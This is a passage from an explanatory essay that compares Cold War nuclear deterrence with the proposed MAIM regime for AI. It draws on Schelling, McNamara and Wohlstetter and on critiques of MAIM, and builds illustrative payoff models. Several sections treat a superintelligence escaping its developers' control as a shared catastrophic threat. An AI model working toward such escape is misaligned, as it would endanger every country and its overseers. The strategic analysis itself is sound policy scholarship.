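# Nuclear deterrence and AI deterrence: what carries over and what does not

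## What are nuclear deterrence and AI deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. AI deterrence is newer and still mainly a proposal. Rival states would discourage one another from racing to superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by threatening to disable any project that came close. The best-known version comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after being struck first.

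The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reports that experts and officials regularly compare the invention of nuclear weapons with the possible arrival of superintelligence, and look for lessons in subjects ranging from the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, to Cold War deterrence theory. Whether deterrence theory applies to AI is a narrower question than whether the two technologies are alike, because the theory consists of specific claims about who threatens whom, with what, and why the threat works, and each claim can be checked against AI.

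### Threats and what they are for

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence, the use of threats to make an adversary stop what it is doing or undo what it has done. The American demand in October 1962 that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba was compellence, because the missiles were already there. Compellence tends to be harder because a state that complies has to back down visibly, whereas a deterred state need only do nothing and can say that it never meant to act.

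The distinction matters for AI because frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time and the projects that build them) already exists. Warning a rival against starting a new and dangerous kind of AI research is deterrence. Ordering it to shut down a programme it is already running is compellence, even if the threatened attack is the same.

Deterrence can work by punishment, which threatens harm in return for an act, or by denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed. Suppose a state values a conquest at 100, thinks it has a 60% chance of success, and expects to lose 20 in the attempt. It will attack if nothing deters it, because its expected gain of 60 exceeds its expected loss of 20. The defender could threaten a punishment that would inflict a loss of 200. If the attacker sees a 40% chance that the defender will carry out the threat, its expected loss rises by 80 to 100, and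 the attack is no longer worthwhile. Alternatively, without threatening retaliation, the defender could build defences that cut the chance of success to 10%. The expected gain would then be 10, which is less than the expected loss of 20.

All of these figures are the attacker's estimates, so a capacity to punish deters only attackers who know about it, and a bluff works as well as a real threat if the attacker believes it. MAD is one of the purest examples of deterrence by punishment in history. MAIM threatens to wreck a project before it succeeds, so it looks more like deterrence by denial, although losing the money and years spent on the project would also be a punishment.

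### From monopoly to mutual assured destruction

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Until then, the Soviet Union could respond to an American nuclear threat by threatening to use its large army in Europe, but not by making a nuclear threat of its own.

The Soviet test ended the American monopoly but did not produce MAD. In the early 1950s the American arsenal was still far larger than the Soviet one, and both sides depended on bombers kept at a limited number of airfields, where a surprise attack might have destroyed many of them on the ground. Two exposed arsenals are dangerous because each side can hope to escape the worst by striking first, and each knows that the other has the same incentive.

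The ability to retaliate after an attack changed this. During the late 1950s and the 1960s, both countries moved part of their forces into hardened underground silos and onto submarines, where a first attack could not reliably destroy them. Retaliation by the surviving forces is called a second strike. Under Robert McNamara, defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, the Pentagon specified how much damage a second strike had to do. At one point, it had to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. The Pentagon called this "assured destruction". Donald Brennan, a strategist who disliked the policy, popularized the acronym MAD, for "mutual assured destruction".

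The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) dates the restraining effect of mutual assured destruction (MAD) on the great powers from the late 1950s. That seems early for the Soviet side, whose long-range missile force was still small and vulnerable during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Foundation also points out that military planners have long considered counterforce attacks, which aim to cripple the other side's nuclear weapons. Both sides therefore had to maintain MAD and could not assume that it would last.

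Mutual assured destruction (MAD) existed between two states that both had the bomb. It restrains the use of a weapon, and it arose only after attempts to keep the weapon in one country's hands had failed. The AI proposal applies earlier, and aims to prevent any one country from gaining a monopoly like the one the United States had on the bomb in 1945.

### What MAIM proposes

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. MAIM is the deterrence part of their strategy. The other two parts are nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors, and competitiveness, which includes making high-end AI chips domestically.

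The argument for MAIM starts with a state watching a rival approach superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may gain a strategic monopoly, meaning that no other state could resist it, even one with nuclear weapons. If the rival loses control, the system threatens everyone, including the rival's own allies. Both outcomes are bad for the watching state, so it has a reason to intervene without knowing which to expect.

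In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry more about how quickly a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent and field one advance after another than about any single weapon, such as a better shield against ballistic missiles. A country like Russia could not rely on American promises of peaceful intent. They think the most plausible route to such a lead is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all AI research and development themselves and each generation builds the next. A rival only months behind at the start might never be able to close the gap.

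*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states have the means to stop a rival's AI project as well as the motive, because AI development is exposed to attack. Frontier projects need billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too big and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most labs is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A capable state could therefore disable a rival's project through anything from covert interference to open attack. The paper describes the threat as preventive sabotage, meaning sabotage that stops a rival from becoming more dangerous later. One of the main disputes about the proposal is whether such a threat is deterrence at all, or preventive war under a milder name.

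Because the motive and the means both exist, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM as the default relationship between AI powers, one that already exists without a treaty. They recommend measures to make it less dangerous. States would discuss red lines (limits whose crossing brings a response), work out an escalation ladder of milder and more serious forms of sabotage, and give each other ways to verify what their AI projects are doing.

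The claim to be the default is easy to misread. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, found it unclear whether the paper predicts how states will behave or recommends how they should. They reconstruct the argument in four steps:

- Superintelligence brings something close to world domination.
- China, if it believes this, prefers the risk of war to American domination.
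- The United States prefers slower AI development to a war with China.
- Both countries therefore settle into restrained development, and peace holds.

They doubt even the first step, because capabilities might advance without a sudden jump, a state that has fallen behind might steal the leader's model, and well-protected nuclear forces might still be able to retaliate against a state with superintelligence.

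In a reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the paper concedes that it could have been clearer and separates its two claims. The descriptive claim is that states can watch and cripple one another's large AI projects, and have reasons to. The normative claim is that they should preserve this mutual vulnerability as the technology changes, for instance by agreeing to keep their computing power centralized.

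A threat deters a government only if the government takes it seriously and holds back because of it. States could plausibly sabotage each other's AI projects, but this does not mean that they already deter each other. The claim that "MAIM is the default" is therefore reasonable if it means that these projects are vulnerable to sabotage, but much weaker if it means that governments are already holding back because of that risk.

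### The comparison with MAD

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares MAIM to MAD. Under both, each rival could cripple the other, both know it, and this knowledge restrains them. In the paper's account, MAIM adds a second shared vulnerability to the nuclear one rather than replacing MAD.

Six months later Hendrycks and Khoja called the parallel "pedagogical" and said that the argument for MAIM rests on features peculiar to AI. They write that MAD works by retaliation and MAIM by preemption. (Preemption usually means attacking an enemy who seems about to strike, so the word is contentious here.) They find a closer nuclear parallel in the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. By their account, MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for most of a century, whereas MAIM has to hold off dangerous AI projects only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

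This clarification is fair, but if the parallel is only a teaching aid, MAD's record is not evidence that MAIM would work. Much of MAIM's appeal comes from that record, because two hostile superpowers went decades without a nuclear war under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja still rely on it when they answer critics. They point out that MAD succeeded even though events strained its assumptions, including rational leaders and a secure second strike. That may well be true, but it only shows that MAD was robust, and critics are asking whether MAIM would be as robust.

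### Seven conditions, and what an analogy has to preserve

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that, in their analysis, made MAD work, and judge whether each holds for AI. Some of the conditions build on a study by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr.

| What made MAD work | Does it hold for AI? |
| --- | --- |
| There is a clear red line, a nuclear attack | No |
| The victim can see the attack coming in time to react | No |
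| The victim knows who is attacking | No |
| The ability to retaliate very likely survives a first strike | Unclear |
| A retaliatory strike very likely succeeds | Unclear |
| It is very hard to lose control of the weapons | Unclear |
| Both sides understand all of the above | No |

Counting the four noes and three unclears is a poor way to judge the analogy, because an analogy supports a conclusion if it preserves the relations that the conclusion depends on. Other differences don't matter. For example, bombs are radioactive and software is not, but deterrence theory doesn't depend on radioactivity.

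Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither side attacks because each expects the other to retaliate. To retaliate, the victim must detect the attack, know who launched it, still have weapons afterwards and get them through to their targets. If each of these four steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, retaliation would follow an attack 81% of the time. If each worked only 60% of the time, retaliation would follow 13% of the time.

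How much this matters depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose an attack would gain the attacker 10. If retaliation would inflict a loss of 1,000, even a 13% chance of it means an expected loss of 130, which is enough to deter the attack. If retaliation would inflict a loss of only 20, the expected loss is about 16 when the steps are reliable, which still deters the attack, but less than 3 when they are not, which doesn't. Under MAD, the penalty was so large that a modest chance of it was enough, which is probably a large part of why MAD could survive some strain on its assumptions. Losing an AI project is a far smaller loss than losing cities, so MAIM has less room for unreliable steps.

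MAIM also depends on a different sequence. A rival has to notice the dangerous project, judge that it has crossed a line, and be both able and willing to disable it, and the state running the project has to expect this. Some of the seven conditions matter less here, or matter in another way:

- Attribution may drop out. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back whether or not it could ever name the saboteur.
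- Survivable retaliation loses its original job, since MAIM does not wait for an attack. It can return on the other side, though, if the owner of the project deters the saboteur by threatening to hit back.
- Control changes its role altogether. Bombs do not launch themselves, which makes them tolerable to keep. The chance that an AI system might escape control is one of the reasons MAIM gives rivals for intervening.

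That leaves the red line, visibility, a strike that works, and mutual understanding. Wildeford and Delaney answer "no" on three of these and "unclear" on one. Their objection therefore still holds against the reply that MAIM is not about retaliation, but it rests on fewer points than the full list suggests. The defender who replied beneath their article accepts that several real differences make MAD much more stable than MAIM, but argues that Wildeford and Delaney overstate the obstacles to MAIM.

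Wildeford and Delaney note that the red line for the five states the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers is launching a weapon, while for every other state it is building one. MAIM is also a response to something being built, so the history of efforts to stop new nuclear programmes may be a better guide to it than the history of the superpower standoff. The record of those efforts is much less reassuring than MAD's, since several countries have built the bomb anyway.

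### How others use the nuclear analogy

MAIM is one of many ideas about AI that borrow from the nuclear domain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that explicitly draw on that domain for lessons about AI and sorts them by the problem they address.

One group of comparisons between nuclear technology and AI covers the early years of the nuclear age, when scientists tried to keep fission research secret and the United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan of 1946, to put atomic energy under international control. A second covers security and strategy, including MAIM. A third is about international institutions that could serve as models for AI, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The last uses rules for nuclear power plants, including the law on who pays for accidents, as a guide for domestic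 regulation of AI safety.

The researchers in Hatz's sample largely agree on where the comparison is strong. Nuclear technology and AI both came out of scientific breakthroughs, are dual-use (they serve civilian and military purposes), and could do harm on a global scale. The researchers also agree on many of the differences. AI is largely software, it changes fast, private companies lead its development, and other states find it hard to monitor. No event has produced a shared view of its dangers as Hiroshima did for the bomb. Scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that this difference is enough reason not to base AI policy on the nuclear analogy.

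Hatz disagrees, because most uses of the analogy do not need the two things to be closely alike. The review's central finding is that the comparison is useful in other ways. First, it supplies concepts and theories that people can use to state precisely how the strategic situations differ. Second, it supplies warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a proposal that locked in one country's lead in AI could be rejected for the same reason. Third, it makes radical ideas respectable, since governments once seriously discussed handing the most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body.

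This is a good defence of the analogy as a way to think, but not as a way to forecast. Hatz cites MAIM as an example of the conceptual kind. The idea of a second strike helps an analyst to ask whether a rival could retaliate after an attack on its data centres, but the answer has to come from facts about data centres. The sample also favours the analogy, because Hatz selected works that use a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI and left out those that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a case or theory. The 43 works are therefore stronger evidence that researchers find the comparison useful than that it leads them to the right answers. Hatz also notes that there has been only one nuclear history, and no further research can rerun it to see which parts were luck.

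Two objections from the autumn of 2026 concern the people in charge of AI more than the technology. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) describes how far the nuclear comparison has spread in American government. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing.

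Gibbons finds the analogy partly useful for command and control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies similarly decide alone to release models that could eventually contribute to harm for millions of people. The comparison brings out the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But a nuclear weapon kills directly, whereas a released model does damage later, when many separate users use it maliciously. Releasing a powerful capability to the public has no nuclear equivalent.

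A theory of AI deterrence that takes its actors from the Cold War has trouble accounting for private companies. Nuclear threats had to deter a handful of national leaders, but a threat meant to stop an attempt to build superintelligence may also have to deter a company's chief executive. A government can promise restraint only to the extent that it controls the company.

LaRoche and Panda (2026), who both work in nuclear policy, reach a related conclusion in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*. They argue that with AI, as with nuclear weapons, the harder and more urgent task is to govern the technology at home before aiming for international frameworks. Two weeks earlier, however, Panda (2026) had recommended in *Trust, but P(verify)* that anyone who wants to check limits on AI study the long history of nuclear verification, including its tedious work on definitions and the case for doing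 the technical preparation before a political opening appears.

Hendrycks and Khoja instead expect states to begin with the threats each can make alone, and think pressure from those threats will lead governments to accept verification they would otherwise resist. The pressure might also push governments to take control of their AI companies, which would address part of LaRoche and Panda's concern. But a government that cannot yet stop a company on its own territory cannot give in to a rival's threat, even if it believes the threat.

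## What is held hostage in each case?

Under MAD, a government holds back from a nuclear attack to save its own population. Under MAIM, it holds back to save an AI project, but it may have to give up most of the project to do so.

### Populations as hostages

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished the power to hurt from plain force. Force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, because it does not depend on what the other side wants. The power to hurt is useful only because people will change their behaviour to avoid pain, so they have to expect the pain and be able to escape it by giving way.

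Taking a hostage is the simplest use of this power, and nuclear strategists described whole populations as hostages. In most earlier wars, an army had to defeat the enemy's army before it could threaten the people behind it. With long-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could each kill tens of millions of the other's people without first defeating its armed forces. Neither gained anything from the killing itself, so each could believe that the other would spare its civilians if it held back.

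In *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara (1964) told President Johnson that nobody could say precisely how much the United States had to hold at risk. He suggested a quarter of the Soviet population, or 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of Soviet industry. He thought losses on that scale would destroy the Soviet Union as a national society. By 1968 he was asking for somewhat less.

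Diminishing returns did much to set both standards, and neither rested on evidence about what Soviet leaders would tolerate. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had both worked for McNamara, later published the estimates in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). About 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 30% of the Soviet population and destroy 76% of industry, while 800 would raise the figures only to 39% and 77%. Publicity about these estimates helped to make the threat work. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on them says that people knew and debated them at the time, and that McNamara used the same figures in his annual statements to Congress.

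### An agreement to stay vulnerable

In another memorandum to Johnson, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF* (1966), McNamara gave the nuclear forces two jobs. One was assured destruction, and the other was damage limitation, which meant protecting American people and industry if war came anyway. These aims conflict when both sides pursue them, because if one country could shield its cities from missiles, the other would no longer hold them hostage.

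The conflict became a practical problem when both countries developed defences against ballistic missiles. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* lists the Soviet system being built around Moscow among the events that were forcing a decision on Nike-X, the American equivalent. The State Department's history of the debate includes the argument that the United States should rely on its capacity for assured destruction instead. A system that protected only 25 cities would also have been hard to justify to voters, presumably because most of them lived outside those cities.

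A missile defence also gives the other side a reason to overwhelm it. A companion draft memorandum from McNamara to Johnson recommended spending $3.2 billion over five years on Poseidon, a submarine missile with several warheads that could each hit a different target. If one missile carries ten warheads, the defender needs at least ten interceptors to stop them all. As long as the missile is cheaper than the interceptors, the attacker can restore the threat for less than the defender paid to remove it. Both countries then end up poorer and as exposed as before.

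The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 spared the United States and the Soviet Union some of this expense by barring them from defending their whole territory against missiles. Each could defend two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, so its only site protected weapons and left every American city exposed. That choice fits MAD, which depends on people being vulnerable and retaliatory weapons being safe.

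### The project in place of the population

MAIM puts AI projects at risk. Possible targets include data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the AI models themselves, and the people who build or fund them. Karl Mueller of RAND lists these in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do a broad range of tasks at least as well as people.)

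*Superintelligence Strategy* tries to avoid holding the general population hostage. It recommends building large data centres in remote areas, so that an attack on one would not endanger a city. Mueller mentions the opposite tactic, in which a state places likely targets near civilians to make an attack look more likely to escalate. Remote data centres would save lives if deterrence failed, but they would also make an attack easier to order.

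Threatening data centres rather than millions of lives is a moral improvement on MAD, but it is a weaker threat, partly because data centres are worth less than cities. It is also weaker because the data centres under threat are themselves what the rival fears, whereas under MAD the exposed populations were separate from the dangerous weapons. A government has no wish to destroy the cities of a state that leaves it alone, but it might want that state's most advanced data centres gone even if the state is behaving well. Its promise to spare them is therefore harder to believe, which makes it harder to meet Schelling's condition that the victim can avoid the harm by giving way.

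### If halting costs as much as being hit

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a more direct version of this problem in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND commentary of March 2025. They argue, in a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a state would lose "essentially the same" by halting AI development as by suffering a MAIM attack, because it would lose its programme either way. A rival could therefore fully believe the threat and still carry on. *Refining MAIM*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against conditions for deterrence drawn from earlier research and concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet them. One condition is that the threatened loss must outweigh what the target could gain.

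Under MAD, by contrast, a state that refrains from a nuclear attack keeps its cities, economy and arsenal, so it gives up almost nothing.

A simple model shows how much the objection matters. It is the author's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let W be the value of winning the race to superintelligence and p the chance of finishing undisturbed. If a rival disables the project, the state loses c, plus any further harm X that the rival inflicts. Halting costs h. Racing is then worth pW − (1 − p)(c + X) on average, and halting is worth −h, so racing pays if

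p > (c + X − h) / (W + c + X)

With W = 100 and c = 10, the results are:

| Situation | X | h | Racing pays if the chance of finishing is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halting costs as much as being hit | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Halting costs much less | 0 | 2 | 7% |
| Halting is free | 0 | 0 | 9% |
| The rival also threatens other assets | 50 | 2 | 36% |
| The rival also threatens cities | 1,000 | 2 | 91% |

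The top row represents the objection of Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr. The state loses 10 whether it halts or gets hit, so any chance of success makes racing worthwhile. If the state loses only 2 by halting, the threat can work, but the rival has to persuade it that sabotage would succeed at least 93% of the time. With cities at stake, sabotage that worked one time in ten would be enough to deter it.

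### Can the threat be repaired?

Hendrycks and Khoja give several answers to the objection. One is that they would tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion. A state that gave up only the recursion could keep selling and using ordinary AI, so h would be small in the model.

This rebuts the claim that the two losses are equal, but the threat remains weak. Even if halting lost the state nothing (h = 0), the threshold would rise only to 9%, because the loss of the project is too small compared with the prize. The threshold falls if the state doubts that its rival will leave a limited programme alone. Suppose halting loses the state 2 but leaves an even chance of losing the project anyway, which adds an expected loss of 5. The threshold then drops to about 3%.

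How much a state loses by halting also depends on what its rival does with its own project. A state that stops alone may face the domination it feared, which would make h far larger than c. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence slows both sides. If that is right, h can stay low, but only if each government expects the other to slow down.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If this protection costs the state 10 whether or not anyone attacks, the threshold rises from 7% to 16% with X = 0 and h = 2. However, the protection would also improve the project's chance of surviving. If it raised that chance from 5% to 30%, the state would have a reason to race, where before it had a reason to halt.

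They also argue that MAIM could be useful even against a state that races anyway. Smaller interventions would show that state how seriously its rivals took the matter. If it ignored these interventions and hardened its project, the rivals would have good evidence of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". This is a reasonable account of how states might manage a confrontation, but it implies that threatening the project may not be enough, and the later steps presumably involve threatening something else.

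In the model, that means raising X. Mueller reaches a similar conclusion about threats in the other direction, meant to deter attacks on AI projects. He expects punishment would have to hurt the attacking state more than tit-for-tat damage to its AI sector would. But a threat to escalate is harder to believe. If a state sees only a one-in-five chance that its rival will carry out a threat worth 50, the expected harm is 10, and the threshold is 15% instead of 36%.

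Nuclear weapons partly solve this problem, because even a small chance of their use is frightening. But if MAIM relied on them to make X large enough, it would again hold cities hostage, as MAD does, and so depend on the threat it seemed to replace.

Those hostages still exist. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable against well-organized nuclear forces. New ways to harm people at a distance would only add to the existing "mutual hostages". A state that reached AGI first could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival and would have limited power to coerce one.

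If Fearon is right, the prize is smaller. With W = 30, c = 10, X = 0 and h = 2, the threshold rises from 7% to 20%. Deterrence becomes easier because nuclear deterrence still works, but rivals also have less reason to sabotage the project. MAIM's advocates expect a much larger prize, which would make their threat both more necessary and less likely to succeed.

### Vulnerability by physics and by choice

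The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, but MAD continued because American defences still could not stop a full-scale Russian attack. Mueller attributes mutual nuclear vulnerability far more to physics than to any American willingness to be held hostage. Intercepting missiles is hard, and a few warheads that get through can do enormous damage, so the defence each country gave up under the treaty probably would not have worked.

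Companies can make their AI projects less vulnerable by improving security, keeping copies of their models and spreading their computing over more sites. Keeping the projects exposed would therefore take a deliberate decision. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI development in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. A pledge to do so would be the closest counterpart to the ABM Treaty.

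The best argument for the pledge is that it keeps projects open to milder attacks, which gives a frightened government an option short of bombing. According to *Against racing to AGI*, improved security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks increasingly infeasible. Rivals could then stop a project only with missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

Still, the pledge would be harder to make and keep than the ABM Treaty was. Mueller notes that the American AI sector is so large and duplicative that making it vulnerable enough to reassure a rival would be physically difficult. It would also be politically difficult, because private companies own most of it. Many measures that stop saboteurs also stop thieves, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends that labs keep their models out of terrorists' hands. A government would therefore have to tell its companies to protect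 their models from criminals without protecting them too well from China.

Cheating would also be easier to hide. Missile defences need large radars that take years to build. American intelligence spotted a suspicious one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the treaty. Satellite photographs would not show a backup copy of a model or stricter checks on staff.

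Some critics would instead protect the projects. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while hiding, dispersing and hardening their own systems. In his view, MAIM inverts MAD, which depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend making the AI sector more resilient, using the measures that stabilized the Cold War rivalry as their model.

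Both camps can find support in MAD because it required exposed cities and protected weapons, and an AI project resembles both. It is like the cities because it is what a rival threatens, which suggests leaving it exposed, but it is also a source of military power like the weapons, which suggests protecting it. Mazarr can recommend protection partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single project would give its owner complete dominance. If he is wrong, a protected project would be as alarming as Hendrycks and Khoja fear.

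### A rook for a queen

Under MAD, the two populations were roughly equal hostages. The Soviet Union had no reason to trade Leningrad for Chicago, even when its arsenal was smaller. AI projects are not equal in this way. Mueller, citing the earlier commentary with Rehman and Mazarr, compares a state that is losing the AI race to a chess player who might willingly give up a rook to take the opponent's queen.

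Suppose winning the race is worth 100, losing it is worth −100, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning. The leader can expect to gain 60 and the laggard to lose 60. Now suppose the laggard disables the leader's project, the leader retaliates in kind, and the race ends with each side having lost 10. The leader is 70 worse off than it expected to be, and the laggard is 50 better off. The leader's threat to destroy the laggard's project therefore does not deter the laggard. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten more than 50 in additional harm to something other than AI.

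This depends on how bad it is to come second. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the United States go first, steal or copy the results, and put them to better use. If losing the race means a loss of only 10, the laggard in the example can expect a gain of 12, and an exchange of attacks would leave it 22 worse off. A laggard that expects to catch up later has little reason to accept such an exchange. So the asymmetry is most dangerous when the laggard believes that the winner will take everything, which is also the belief behind MAIM.

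### Does uncontrolled AI make everyone a hostage?

An AI that escaped its owner's control could threaten every country. This shared danger might seem to restrain everyone the way nuclear weapons do, without any government having to make a threat.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it does not. The paper starts with a state that is considering a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of striking. If waiting is safe, the strike pays only if the prize is larger than

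(I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I = 1 and D = 1,000, a strike with a 10% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 9,010. Greater damage from retaliation raises that threshold. MAD deters in this way, and it works because a state that waits survives.

In an AI race, a state that waits may still face domination or catastrophe if its rival carries on.

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control, in which case every state loses 1,000. Otherwise, its builder gains 100 and the other side gains nothing. A state that builds first has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. If it holds back and its rival builds instead, its expected payoff is −100. Building is better by 90, and would still be better by 90 if the loss were a million, because the state faces the same chance of catastrophe either way.

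The result changes if the state's restraint makes the rival's restraint more likely. If neither builds, both get 0, which is better than −10. Let r be the chance that the rival goes ahead after the state stops. Stopping is then worth −100r, so it beats building if r is below 10%. If the catastrophe would be a loss of 10,000, stopping is better as long as r is below 91%. A larger shared danger does favour restraint, provided a government has some reason to think its rival will match it. This is consistent with *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which adds existential and systemic risks to a model of the AGI race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

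So an uncontrolled AI may endanger everyone without making them hostages in Schelling's sense. A hostage's safety depends on a bargain, but a state that holds back is still in danger if its rival carries on. The ability to disable the rival's project could help, because it lowers r. A government would find it easier to stop its own project if it knew it could also stop its rival's.

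## Does AI deterrence have a second strike?

The ability to disable a rival's AI project is a first-strike capability. Nuclear deterrence came to depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked. Strategists disagree about whether AI deterrence has or needs anything similar.

### Why survival matters more than size

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued against the belief, held by many Western politicians and writers in the 1950s, that two nuclear powers would deter each other almost automatically. He criticized, for example, the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that aggression would be folly for the Russians even if they had ten thousand missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers.

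Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would arrive. Wohlstetter estimated that a bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack, even if it stood alone at its own base in a shelter that would survive unless it was inside the bomb crater. The Soviet Union could aim a thousand missiles at each bomber, so each missile would need only a 1.4% chance of destroying its target to produce those odds.

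Deterrence therefore depends on what would be left after an attack. A country with 1,000 bombers, 1% of which would survive, could retaliate with 10, while a country with 50 missiles, 60% of which would survive, could retaliate with 30. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on Wohlstetter's essay, accepted this reasoning but concluded that the American force had to be overwhelming. Wohlstetter had less confidence in numbers, because one outdated bomb could destroy a great many modern aircraft on the ground.

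Surviving the attack is only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. The retaliatory force also has to be safe and affordable in peacetime. Leaders have to be able to decide to retaliate and pass on the order. The weapons have to reach enemy territory, get through its defences and destroy targets that may be well sheltered. An attacker can choose the moment and concentrate on whichever hurdle is hardest for the defender.

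Spreading bombers over more airfields helps only up to a point, because a new base costs the defender far more than one extra weapon costs the attacker. Keeping bombers in the air was not an easy solution either. Wohlstetter pointed out that the average American bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4% of the time, and that some of those flights carried no bombs, although many people believed that a third of the force was airborne and ready at any time.

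Submarines offered better protection because an attacker can't aim at something it can't find. The first American submarine armed with Polaris missiles went on patrol in 1960. Suppose a country has 20 such submarines at sea and an enemy has a 90% chance of sinking each one. If the chances are independent, at least one submarine survives 88% of the time. To have a 90% chance of sinking all 20, the enemy would need a 99.5% chance against each. But the chances might not be independent, because a new detection method could expose every submarine at once, and then having 20 would help little.

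Both superpowers took years to build forces like these. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* describes the period from 1953 to 1961 as a "delicate balance" and dates mutual deterrence only from 1968.

### What a first strike has to be worth

The first-strike formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how much survivability matters. As before, π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of striking. The strike pays only if the prize, V, is worth more than

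V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I = 1, the thresholds are:

| Chance of disarming the enemy (π) | Prize needed if D = 100 | Prize needed if D = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 910 | 9,010 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 1,002 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 112 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 11 |

If a defender made its arsenal ten times as destructive while the attacker's chance of disarming it rose from 90% to 99%, the threshold would fall from 12 to 11, and the defender would be no safer.

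The formula assumes that waiting is safe, but in a crisis it may not be. Suppose a government thinks that waiting carries an even chance of being attacked and losing 100. Waiting is then worth −50. If π is 0.5, the threshold for striking first falls from 102 to 2, so almost any advantage would justify a strike. If π is 0.1, it falls only from 910 to 410. Each side also knows that the other is tempted, and Schelling called the resulting spiral the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Survivable forces limit this spiral because neither side gains much by going first.

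### A race in which waiting is not safe

In the AI race modelled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two states compete to deploy AGI. Here π is the chance that the first system deployed is safe, and it rises with the time spent on safety research. The first state to deploy is the leader, and the other gets a share S of the benefits. If the system is unsafe, both suffer D. Their expected payoffs are:

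- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

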